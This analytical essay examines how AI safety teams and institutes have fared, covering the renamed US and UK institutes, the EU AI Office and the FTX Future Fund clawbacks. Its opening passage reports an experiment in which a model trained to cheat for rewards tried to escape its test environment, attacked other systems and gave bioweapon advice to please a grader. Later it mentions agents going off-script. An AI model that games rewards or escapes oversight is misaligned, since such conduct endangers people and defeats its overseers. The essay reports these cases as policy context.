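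Anthropic's alignment teams, by contrast, do work that also improves its products. In one experiment, the company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. None of the released Anthropic models tested in the same cybersecurity simulations behaved as badly. A model that cheats is dangerous, but it is also a poor product because customers want the work done properly. Staff who remove such flaws are therefore useful to the business even if nobody there worries about catastrophes.

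Microsoft is the clearest exception to the explanation that useful teams survive. It closed the team that worked with product designers and kept the office that writes rules. The rules are arguably useful too, because customers and regulators ask for them, but no case could disprove the explanation if a team's survival counts as proof that it was useful.

Meta's Responsible AI team is another partial exception, since it worked on making products fairer and safer but still lost its independence. Most of its members moved to the product group, so Meta evidently valued their skills. OpenAI's Superalignment team is difficult to classify because a way to supervise very capable models would have great commercial value, but probably not soon enough to help the team compete for chips in the next quarter.

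Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who must approve relevant decisions to develop or release models. The company has promised such a post in every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. The post's survival suggests that a role with the power to object lasts longer when company procedures require the holder's approval, although Anthropic can rewrite those procedures.

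Anthropic's record may owe more to its founders' beliefs than to the usefulness of its teams. The founders started the company partly out of concern about AI's risks, whereas Google, Microsoft and Meta added ethics teams to existing businesses. Four companies are too few to separate the two explanations reliably.

Being useful to a company seems to protect safety researchers and their methods better than it protects their power to stop something. In 2026 Anthropic expanded its alignment teams but dropped its firmest promise to pause. Meta moved its Responsible AI staff into a product group and left no separate team to challenge that group.

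## The US AI Safety Institute after the 2025 change of government

AI companies mostly changed their safety teams gradually as competition grew, but a government's priorities can change the day a new president takes office. The US AI Safety Institute faced such a change in January 2025, less than fifteen months after the previous administration had announced the institute. Within weeks, the press was predicting its end. It survived, but the new administration changed its name and duties.

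### Created by executive order

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of October 2023. Within days the Commerce Department announced the institute to support the duties the order had given the department, according to its *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023). The department placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement and technical standards. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was taking part in Britain's AI Safety Summit at the time. An executive order instructs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, so the administration could announce an institute at the summit, whereas a bill might have taken years or failed.

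NIST was in many ways a good host. It was founded in 1901, keeps the country's official time and has set national encryption standards, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). An office there could present AI testing as a branch of measurement and keep some distance from politics. But NIST is part of the Commerce Department, and the president chooses the commerce secretary.

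The executive order gave the institute little security, because any later president could rescind it without Congress. The 2024 Republican platform had called the order "dangerous" and promised to rescind it, according to The National. Because no act of Congress authorized the institute, a new commerce secretary could also rewrite its duties or abolish it.

The institute's budget was $10 million a year, so closing it would have saved almost nothing, but few people outside it would have lost money. NIST also ran the CHIPS programme, which had $39 billion to encourage companies to make semiconductors in the United States. When the government cut that programme's staff in 2025, it kept some of them because companies were still receiving payments, according to Axios (2025). The safety institute paid no companies, so it didn't have this protection.

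The institute's staff were also easy to dismiss. Most were on probation because the institute was new. Probation for new federal employees usually lasts a year or two, and the Association of American Universities (AAU) notes that they have limited rights against dismissal during that time. In early 2025, agencies sent many probationary employees dismissal notices that cited poor performance, though some had just received good reviews and others had not worked long enough to be reviewed.

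The Biden administration had hired 250 AI specialists across the government by October 2024, according to Lawfare (2025). They brought expertise that the government lacked, but many were still on probation when the presidency changed hands.

### From the order's repeal to the dismissals

President Donald Trump repealed the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Meyer (2025) points out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that this did not close the institute. The Commerce Department had set it up, and only a further decision could end it. But the institute's stated purpose had been to help carry out the repealed order.

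The institute soon had no permanent leader to argue for a new purpose. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year. Elizabeth Kelly, whom Raimondo had chosen as the institute's first director, announced in early February that she was leaving.

That month, world leaders met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, a successor to the first summit, in Britain, where the institute had made its debut. The institute's staff were not invited, a clear sign that it had lost standing. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", Axios reported.

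On 19 February, news emerged that NIST was preparing to dismiss probationary staff. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) put the number at up to about 500, and Lawfare later reported 497. NIST had roughly 3,400 employees, so this was about one in seven.

Some early reports treated the plan as if NIST had already carried it out. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described the institute as "gutted", and Meyer wrote that it seemed "effectively done for". Bloomberg Government reported more cautiously that the institute's staff could face cuts and that, according to some of its sources, officials had not yet decided how many people to dismiss.

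The forecasts were wrong. Axios and Route Fifty's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees, including CHIPS staff* (2025), both citing unnamed sources, reported that NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on Monday 3 March, about a seventh of the planned number.

Neither outlet gave a separate figure for the safety institute, and no official one appears to be public. But 42 of the 73 worked in the CHIPS offices, so the institute lost at most 31 people that day. The true number was probably much lower, because those 31 came from across the rest of NIST and Axios reported that no technical staff were among the 73. The institute may still have lost a few administrators or policy staff. Axios later said in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* that the institute had narrowly avoided major cuts.

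These figures leave out people who resigned. Staff who expect to lose their jobs often look for new ones, and AI specialists could find them easily. CIO Dive reported that by May there were concerns about key staff leaving NIST and about proposed cuts to its budget. The threat of dismissal may therefore have led more people to leave the institute than were dismissed.

It is also unclear why NIST dismissed so few people. A federal court in California had recently ruled that the government's personnel agency could not order other agencies to fire staff, and some agencies had begun taking people back. That may have made NIST more cautious, although one dismissed employee complained that NIST had ignored the ruling. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, may also have wanted to keep the technical staff. At his confirmation hearing he had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding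 of AI, and he favoured a "light-touch" approach based on standards.

Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022, yet the CHIPS offices accounted for more than half of the dismissals. An act of Congress can keep a programme in existence, but it does not protect individual jobs, and the newest employees remain easy to fire. In March 2025, employees' probationary status was a greater danger to the safety institute than its lack of a statute.

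### The old and new mandates

The lack of a statute mattered more in June, when Lutnick changed the institute's name and duties by announcement. Dropping "safety" from the name also had support outside the White House. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who later sponsored the bill to make the centre permanent, had said in February that he would reintroduce a bill to rename it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The administration had considered keeping the word and calling it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. According to Axios, an early draft of the announcement gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before.

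The final version changed more. The table compares the duties announced in November 2023 with those that Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025.

| Subject | November 2023 | June 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models | Guidelines on security, and help for industry with voluntary standards | Kept, without "safety" |
| Testing | Evaluation of the most advanced models, and test environments for studying emerging risks and known impacts | Unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" | Kept, but narrower |
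| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | No mention | Dropped |
| Discrimination and privacy | Less discrimination by algorithms, and AI that preserves privacy | No mention | Dropped |
| Outside partners | Academia, industry, government and civil society | Main government contact for industry, with agreements for developers and evaluators | Narrower |
| Other federal agencies | General coordination | Joint work with named departments and the intelligence agencies | Kept, more specific |
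| Other countries | Work with similar institutes in allied nations | Resistance to unnecessary foreign regulation, and US dominance of international standards | Replaced |
| Foreign AI systems | No mention | Study of rivals' abilities, the adoption of foreign systems, and hidden backdoors | Added |

The entry on discrimination and privacy comes from the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The other duties come from the Commerce Department's announcements.

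Some of the apparent changes had begun under Biden. The institute already focused on national security, and the new administration largely kept that focus. In November 2024 the institute formed a taskforce with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health to test AI models for dangers to national security, including those involving nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and critical infrastructure. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to an update to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

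The change in foreign relations was sharper. In the month it formed the taskforce, the United States was also to host the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, in San Francisco. About half a year later, the centre's duties included opposing other governments' AI rules, which may make it harder for the centre to share test results with those governments.

The phrase "demonstrable risks" could also have narrowed the centre's work. Managers who read it strictly could have refused to study any danger that had not yet caused harm, such as AI agents escaping human control, which was still easy to dismiss as speculation in June 2025.

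By October 2026 the centre was working on this danger anyway. It joined two security agencies in publishing advice on how companies should respond when AI agents take actions nobody told them to take, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). But agents had already broken into real computer systems, so the advice doesn't show whether the wording had held back earlier work.

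Lutnick's explanation of the change was confusing. He said that standards imposed in the name of national security would no longer limit companies, but promised in the same statement that AI systems would remain secure to "our national security standards". The old institute had little power to limit companies anyway, because it tested their models only with their agreement.

### Repurposing or a new name

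Paulo Carvao (2025) noticed this contradiction the day after the announcement. He thought the administration had confirmed its commitment to AI standards while moving the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". A month later, he took a harsher view of the same decision, describing a choice between two visions of AI policy, one concerned with long-term risks and public accountability, the other with speed and global competition.

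Brad Carson, president of the AI policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as MacKenzie quotes him in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He pointed to the testing of models and the attention to security weaknesses in both American and foreign systems. He also said that Congress still had to give the centre enough resources and authority.

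Carson had criticised the administration in February, when he called the planned cuts at NIST "a gift to China". But his group had a reason to stress continuity, since a government that accepts praise for keeping a programme may find it more awkward to close it later. Technology trade groups were also favourable, and one welcomed the continued emphasis on voluntary testing.

Both readings are partly right because they concern different parts of the mandate. The institute's work on discrimination, privacy and authentic content disappeared from the list, and for people who cared most about those subjects, the change was close to a closure. The tests for catastrophic misuse continued. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to testing under Biden, and the centre was still working with both in July 2026, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026).

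The administration therefore partly repurposed the centre, changing its mandate substantially as well as its name, but leaving most of the work on extreme risks in place. Dropping the word "safety" may even have helped, because it made the centre easier to defend to an administration that disliked the word.

Carvao's worry about accountability looks stronger in hindsight. ABC News reported that by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The centre's June 2025 mandate did not require it either to publish or to stop publishing.

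### The consortium loses the word too

The institute's consortium, a group of companies and other organisations that helped develop guidelines for AI, kept the old name for longer. It had about 280 members by late 2024. On 29 May 2026, almost a year after Lutnick renamed the institute, NIST announced that the AI Safety Institute Consortium would become the NIST AI Consortium.

In its notice, NIST attributed the change to the group's "newly expanded goals", which include innovation and AI adoption. The National reports that NIST also linked the new direction to Trump's AI action plan. Helping businesses adopt AI is a different aim from making it safe, though the two can overlap because businesses are more likely to adopt systems they trust.

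The consortium's work may have changed less than its stated aims. It was to have six task groups, all on measuring and evaluating AI, and to continue some of its earlier projects. NIST also invited new organisations to apply, so the consortium's membership may change more than its methods.

### Directors, money and a missing law

The centre lost two directors in 2026. The first, Collin Burns, left in April when the government asked him to resign. The White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

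Removing him on those grounds made an already hard-to-fill job even harder to fill. Relatively few people know how to test the most advanced AI models, and many of them learned how at the companies that build the models. A director who has worked for one of those companies may have a conflict of interest, but excluding everyone with that background would leave few qualified candidates.

Anthropic was also affected for a time by export restrictions that the Commerce Department introduced in June 2026. According to Financial Express, they followed a dispute that involved the Pentagon and Anthropic's models. The department's own testing centre needed Anthropic's voluntary cooperation, but there is no public evidence that the restrictions interrupted the tests.

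Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had been a senior Energy Department official in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, but an official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). If so, his departure was less disruptive than it appeared, but the centre still needed a director.

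NIST's director, Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over as acting head. He had reportedly spent the previous weeks assessing candidates for the permanent post. The centre at least had a technically qualified leader, but he also had to run the rest of NIST, and the centre still had no permanent director in early November.

Members of both parties thought the centre needed more money, but they had not agreed on an amount. While the House science committee was considering his bill, Obernolte proposed an amendment to give the centre $100 million a year, the amount he thought it needed. He withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know the centre's exact needs. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it, according to FedScoop.

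Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee voted to advance the bill on 25 June. The bill still needed votes in the full House and the Senate, and then the president's signature. Even if it became law, the centre's funding would not be guaranteed, because Congress usually authorises spending in one law and provides the money in another. A later Congress could keep the centre open but give it too little money to do its job.

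A statute would still have mattered in both renamings. Lutnick could not have replaced duties that Congress had written into law, although he might have neglected them. Trump's September 2026 order on the term "Super Intelligence" applies only to non-statutory documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), so it would probably not have changed the centre's name in law if Congress had fixed that name by then.

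Without such a law, the new terms spread quickly. The day after Trump signed the order, NIST updated its general web page on AI, which is now headed *Super intelligence*. The centre was using its third name by mid-October.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel agency, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. None of them comes from the Commerce Department, which runs the government's main centre for testing AI models.

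The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. The Force is also to consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups, AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

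The Force's work overlaps with the centre's. The Force has to review how companies and agencies report breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, and the centre published its own advice on AI incidents less than two weeks after the announcement. One of the centre's partners was the National Security Agency, which belongs to the intelligence community that Clayton heads. The two bodies are therefore connected in practice, but no published document places the centre within the Force or under Clayton.

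The centre's informal reporting to the White House makes its relationship with the Force harder to judge. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News did not identify the White House office that was to receive the reports, so that office may or may not have been connected with the Force. When the Associated Press asked about the centre, the White House did not answer the specific questions and described the Force instead. The administration also had not explained how it would check whether AI companies were keeping the voluntary safety promises they had made in September, a job for which the centre would be an obvious candidate.

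The Force could recommend giving the centre this task and the money to do it, or moving the testing to another department. It seems less likely to propose a new law. Cybernews reports that its charter asks for ways to improve the government's response to AI incidents "under existing authorities". The centre's authority still comes from the commerce secretary.

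## The UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same week the United States announced its own. Neither institute was set up by statute, both countries changed governing party within fifteen months, and both governments dropped "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025. But the British institute's budget is now about eight times the American institute's, and in November 2026 the prime minister read its warnings to members of Parliament.

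### From taskforce to institute

The institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023 with £100 million. Foundation models are the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* describes the money as start-up funding to help Britain build its own abilities in the technology faster, so addressing the dangers was only part of the original purpose. On 7 September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. A minister told Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risks to public safety and global security.

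Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the taskforce. The government modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and promised it the same "delegated authority", according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Presumably this let it make some decisions without waiting for approval from higher up. The Future of Humanity Institute had no comparable authority at Oxford. Hogarth (2023) reported that by the end of October the research team had tripled in capacity and had 150 years of combined experience in frontier AI research.

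On 2 November 2023 Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised it a "permanent footing", but ministers had decided this without an act of Parliament. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so it was not a separate body. Labour kept the institute after winning the election of July 2024.

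### What the new name changed

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* sets out the new remit. The institute would continue to study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It gained a team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

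Fortune (2025) reports that Kyle said the institute's work "won't change" and that Hogarth insisted it had focused on security from the start. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls the new remit a significant departure from the original. At its launch, the institute's subjects ranged from social harms such as bias and misinformation to people completely losing control of AI. Experts who spoke to the press, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, feared a turn from safety to national security, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

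Kyle and his critics could both be right if the institute had spent little time on bias. Ministers did narrow its remit, removing social harms and keeping catastrophic misuse, as happened in Washington a few months later. The institute also continued to work on loss of control, and was still warning the prime minister about it in late 2026.

Kyle spoke only days after JD Vance's speech in Paris, which suggests that British ministers wanted to stay close to the new American administration. Ministers also had economic reasons for the change. Kyle presented it as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy", and on the same day his department announced an agreement with Anthropic on economic uses of AI. The department that ran the testing institute was therefore also seeking a partnership with one of the companies whose models the institute tested.

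Parliament did not have to approve any of this. Kyle (2025) explained the new name in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, ten days after announcing it.

### Why the institute survived

Support from both main parties best explains how the institute survived the 2024 election. The Conservatives had created it, and Labour's manifesto had promised to go further, with "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). In the United States, by contrast, the incoming party had promised to rescind the order behind the American institute. The British institute has not yet worked under a government that opposed its purpose.

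In its June 2025 spending review, the Treasury gave the institute £240 million over four years. DSIT planned to spend £66 million on it in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. A plan of that length makes it easier to hire people and commit to long projects. But the funding came almost a year after the election, so the institute already had political support before this money could help it survive. The spending was also only planned, and inflation would reduce the value of a flat £60 million each year.

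The government added £120 million for the institute in its October 2026 budget, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Spread evenly over the three financial years to 2029/30, this would raise the institute's funding to about £100 million a year. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, had asked for an increase (*Budget Bytes*, 2026). AI companies have less reason to oppose more funding for the institute while they can still refuse its tests.

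The same budget set aside £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate AI agents that go out of control. Both will work on subjects close to the institute's own, so they could share its work but may compete with it for a small number of specialists.

Specialist staff gave ministers a reason to keep the UK institute, because a team that can test frontier models takes years to replace. The institute's early hiring suggests that the government could attract such people when it moved quickly, though the role of pay is harder to judge. Recruitment alone can't protect an institute, since people with rare skills can easily leave if they expect cuts.

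Its work on national security gave the institute an audience outside the technology ministry. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* that AI could now do hacking work that had previously required rare expertise. They relied on the institute's tests, which indicated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every four months, as Quinn reports. The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

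Usefulness can't fully explain this, because the American centre tested for many of the same dangers and had agreements with the same companies, but its budget did not grow. Evidence about dangerous models helps an institute most when the government wants to act on it.

### A ministry abolished around it

In July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and abolished DSIT within days. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). DSIT's other work went to several departments. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes early expert reaction as divided.

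The institute outlasted its host partly because it had no legal identity, so Burnham could move it by announcement. He could also have closed it that way. In a government, one person can override objections to such a move. The Future of Humanity Institute could not change faculties so easily, because people with little reason to agree had to approve the transfer.

Changing hosts is still disruptive and expensive. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, and the former government adviser Matt Clifford called the decision "a big mistake", according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimates that creating a department costs at least £15 million up front and far more in lost productivity.

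That summer the institute took almost two months to answer a Commons committee's request for a meeting, then offered a date when MPs would be away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), told the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way. Byrne did not mention the reorganisation, but it may have caused the delay.

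The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister. In late November it wrote to Burnham that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but stressed that this was highly uncertain. He read passages to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute will publish details of new international standards for the G20 group of large economies to discuss.

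The institute's influence therefore depends heavily on one politician. Burnham admitted to the MPs that he had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister to the cabinet. He asked the institute to publish its letter, and a less sympathetic prime minister might have kept it private. The institute's new department, the Cabinet Office, also leads the adoption of AI across the civil service.

### Access to American models

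Most of the models the institute tests belong to American companies, which share them voluntarily. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a few organisations given Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, as IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety* reports.

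Within weeks, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. This was the first time the company had excluded it from pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. De Zoete told MPs that Anthropic had not given the model to anyone outside the United States.

Later in September, it was reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint treats the Mythos 5.1 decision as a sign that Anthropic was complying. That is plausible, but Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of American organisations.

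The interruption was short, and in October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he cautioned that a country reliant on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

The government promised the extra £120 million that same month, so the institute did not lose political support over a few weeks of uncertain access. A long exclusion would be more serious, because the institute would keep its staff and money but could test models only after they were public, too late to influence their release. A foreign government could therefore weaken an institute that it neither hosts nor funds by blocking its access to models.

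### The law that has not come

In January 2025 the British government said it would put the institute on a statutory footing and soon consult on binding rules for the most powerful models (Society for Computers & Law, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). It had not introduced a bill by the end of that year, and its AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. The next day, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support an MP's proposed ban but were exploring narrower measures.

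Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*.

In November, a Commons committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill and listed ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to access models. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, with the power to pause dangerous training and prohibit releases, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. One advantage of keeping the two separate is that companies may share more with scientists who can't punish them. But Parliament could then pass such a bill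 and still leave the institute without a statute of its own.

The institute has lasted because three prime ministers from two parties wanted it. Nothing in law would stop a fourth from closing it.

### The EU AI Office

The European Union has already given its AI Office the legal backing that Britain promised its institute. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the office inside its technology department in January 2024. The AI Act, which became law later that year, made the Commission responsible for supervising companies that provide general-purpose AI models and required it to entrust this work to the office.

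These companies' duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and test models, if necessary with access to the source code. It can also order a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the European market, whereas the British institute can only ask for access and offer advice. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

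Repealing the AI Act would be slow and difficult. The Commission would have to propose the repeal, and the European Parliament and the Council would both have to approve it. Approval in the Council normally requires at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. No European leader could repeal the Act alone, the way Trump revoked the order behind the American institute.

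The EU AI Office is less secure than its powers. The AI Act defines the office as a function of the European Commission and treats references to it as references to the Commission. The Act also leaves the Commission free to organise its own departments. The Commission could therefore rename the office, merge it with another unit or leave it short of staff without changing the law. It would still have to supervise the companies, but the Act does not set how many staff it must assign or how often it must use its powers.

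European legislators can also postpone duties without repealing them. In 2026 they passed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. It moved the Act's main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. Similar duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

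The Omnibus took effect six days before the first of these duties was due to apply. The office has so far kept its new powers over general-purpose models, but companies gained another year or more to prepare for the other rules.

### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in 2024. By May 2026 it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the name used in DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names, but Australia still calls its body an AI Safety Institute. That May, the British and Australian institutes agreed to share research and information about frontier models and to make staff exchanges possible. Such agreements let the institutes share what they learn but do not guarantee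 that companies will give them models. Four months later, the White House asked American companies to withhold their models, even though Britain belonged to the network.

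## Charities that depend on one funder, and the collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Independent charities have no host to close them, but many get most of their income from one donor. If that donor stops giving and nobody replaces the money, the charity must shrink or close. AI safety charities learned how quickly this can happen in November 2022, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed less than nine months after it opened.

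### The Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried decided at 20 to earn as much as he could and give it all away. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and in February 2022 its charitable arm, the FTX Foundation, launched the Future Fund to support projects that would improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle distribute up to $1 billion, according to its *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022). The safe development of AI was one of its main interests.

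Bankman-Fried was the foundation's main donor, but Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also contributed large sums. All three held senior jobs in his companies, so having four donors gave grantees no more protection than having one.

The fund tried to give money away quickly. Its team of four gave applicants three weeks to apply in the first open round and received about 1,700 applications. The fund particularly wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some universities moved more slowly. Staff at several University of California campuses asked for the foundation's address and tax details, and one at Irvine wrote that the university could not confirm the foundation's charitable status. A small charity may have nobody whose job is to make such checks, though they would not have revealed what was wrong at FTX.

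The FTX Future Fund said it had awarded $160 million by 1 September 2022, according to Fortune (2022), but the EA Forum's *Future Fund* puts its grants at around $100 million. The lower figure may leave out money promised but not yet paid, since the fund paid some grants in instalments. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reports that the fund had earmarked $30 million for AI safety.

The Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November 2022. They wrote in an open letter that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor", as Fortune (2022) reported. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

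### Promises, payments and reputation

When the Future Fund collapsed, grantees still waiting for money lost it, and any who had already hired staff or signed a lease had the costs without the income. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), summarising a Reuters report, describes other grantees who tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to.

Grantees who had already been paid were also at risk of clawback, a bankruptcy estate's legal demand for the return of money already paid. Unlike a payment to a supplier, a donation brings the company nothing of similar value that its creditors can use. If the company was already insolvent when it donated, the estate can ask for the money back, even if the charity acted honestly and has spent it. US federal law generally lets an estate reclaim donations made within two years before the bankruptcy filing. The Future Fund was less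 than a year old, so all its grants fell within that period.

In 2024 the bankruptcy court's independent examiner reported on these demands, and Molly quotes the main findings in *FTX Examiner Report*, a post from Open Philanthropy's legal team. The estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 donations by FTX companies. They pursued the largest first and decided that the smallest were not worth the cost. Without going to court, they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits, an average of a little under $1.4 million each. These figures cover all of FTX's charitable giving, so AI safety groups account for only part of them.

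Molly knew of many grantees who got a clawback letter even though they had received less than $50,000. She also warned readers to assume that FTX's lawyers would see any comments they posted. Such caution is sensible, but it has probably kept many settlements from becoming public.

The damage to reputation is harder to measure. Fortune reported that the fund had given $15 million to Longview, a grant-making organisation that listed the fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, among its advisers. William MacAskill, who co-founded the effective altruism movement, advised both bodies. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many AI safety charities had ties to the movement. Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley charity that serves AI safety researchers, said that web traffic and activity fell after the collapse at almost everything close to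 the movement.

### Two grantees

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, received at least $6.5 million from FTX in 2022. In October 2023, FTX's bankruptcy estate asked the court for a subpoena to learn more about these payments and any contracts behind them, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The request was an early step and didn't establish that the center had to return anything. But it came almost a year after the bankruptcy, and until then the center could not be sure how much of the money it would keep.

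Lightcone runs LessWrong, an online forum where researchers publish a lot of AI safety work, and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley. It had received around $4 million from FTX and spent almost all of it by the time of the collapse, mostly on its websites and on shared offices for researchers. Lightcone says it offered the FTX estate a large share of its remaining assets and cash. The estate refused without making a counter-offer, and then sued.

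Lightcone Infrastructure eventually settled. It reports returning around half of what it had received and spending another 15% on legal fees. On grants of $4 million, that is roughly $2 million returned and $600,000 in fees. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, spent most of his energy in 2023 on the legal defence.

An independent charity can spend a grant faster than the Future of Humanity Institute could at Oxford, where much of its money went unspent while it waited for permission to hire. Being able to spend quickly made the clawback worse for Lightcone, which had already spent the money when the FTX estate asked for it back.

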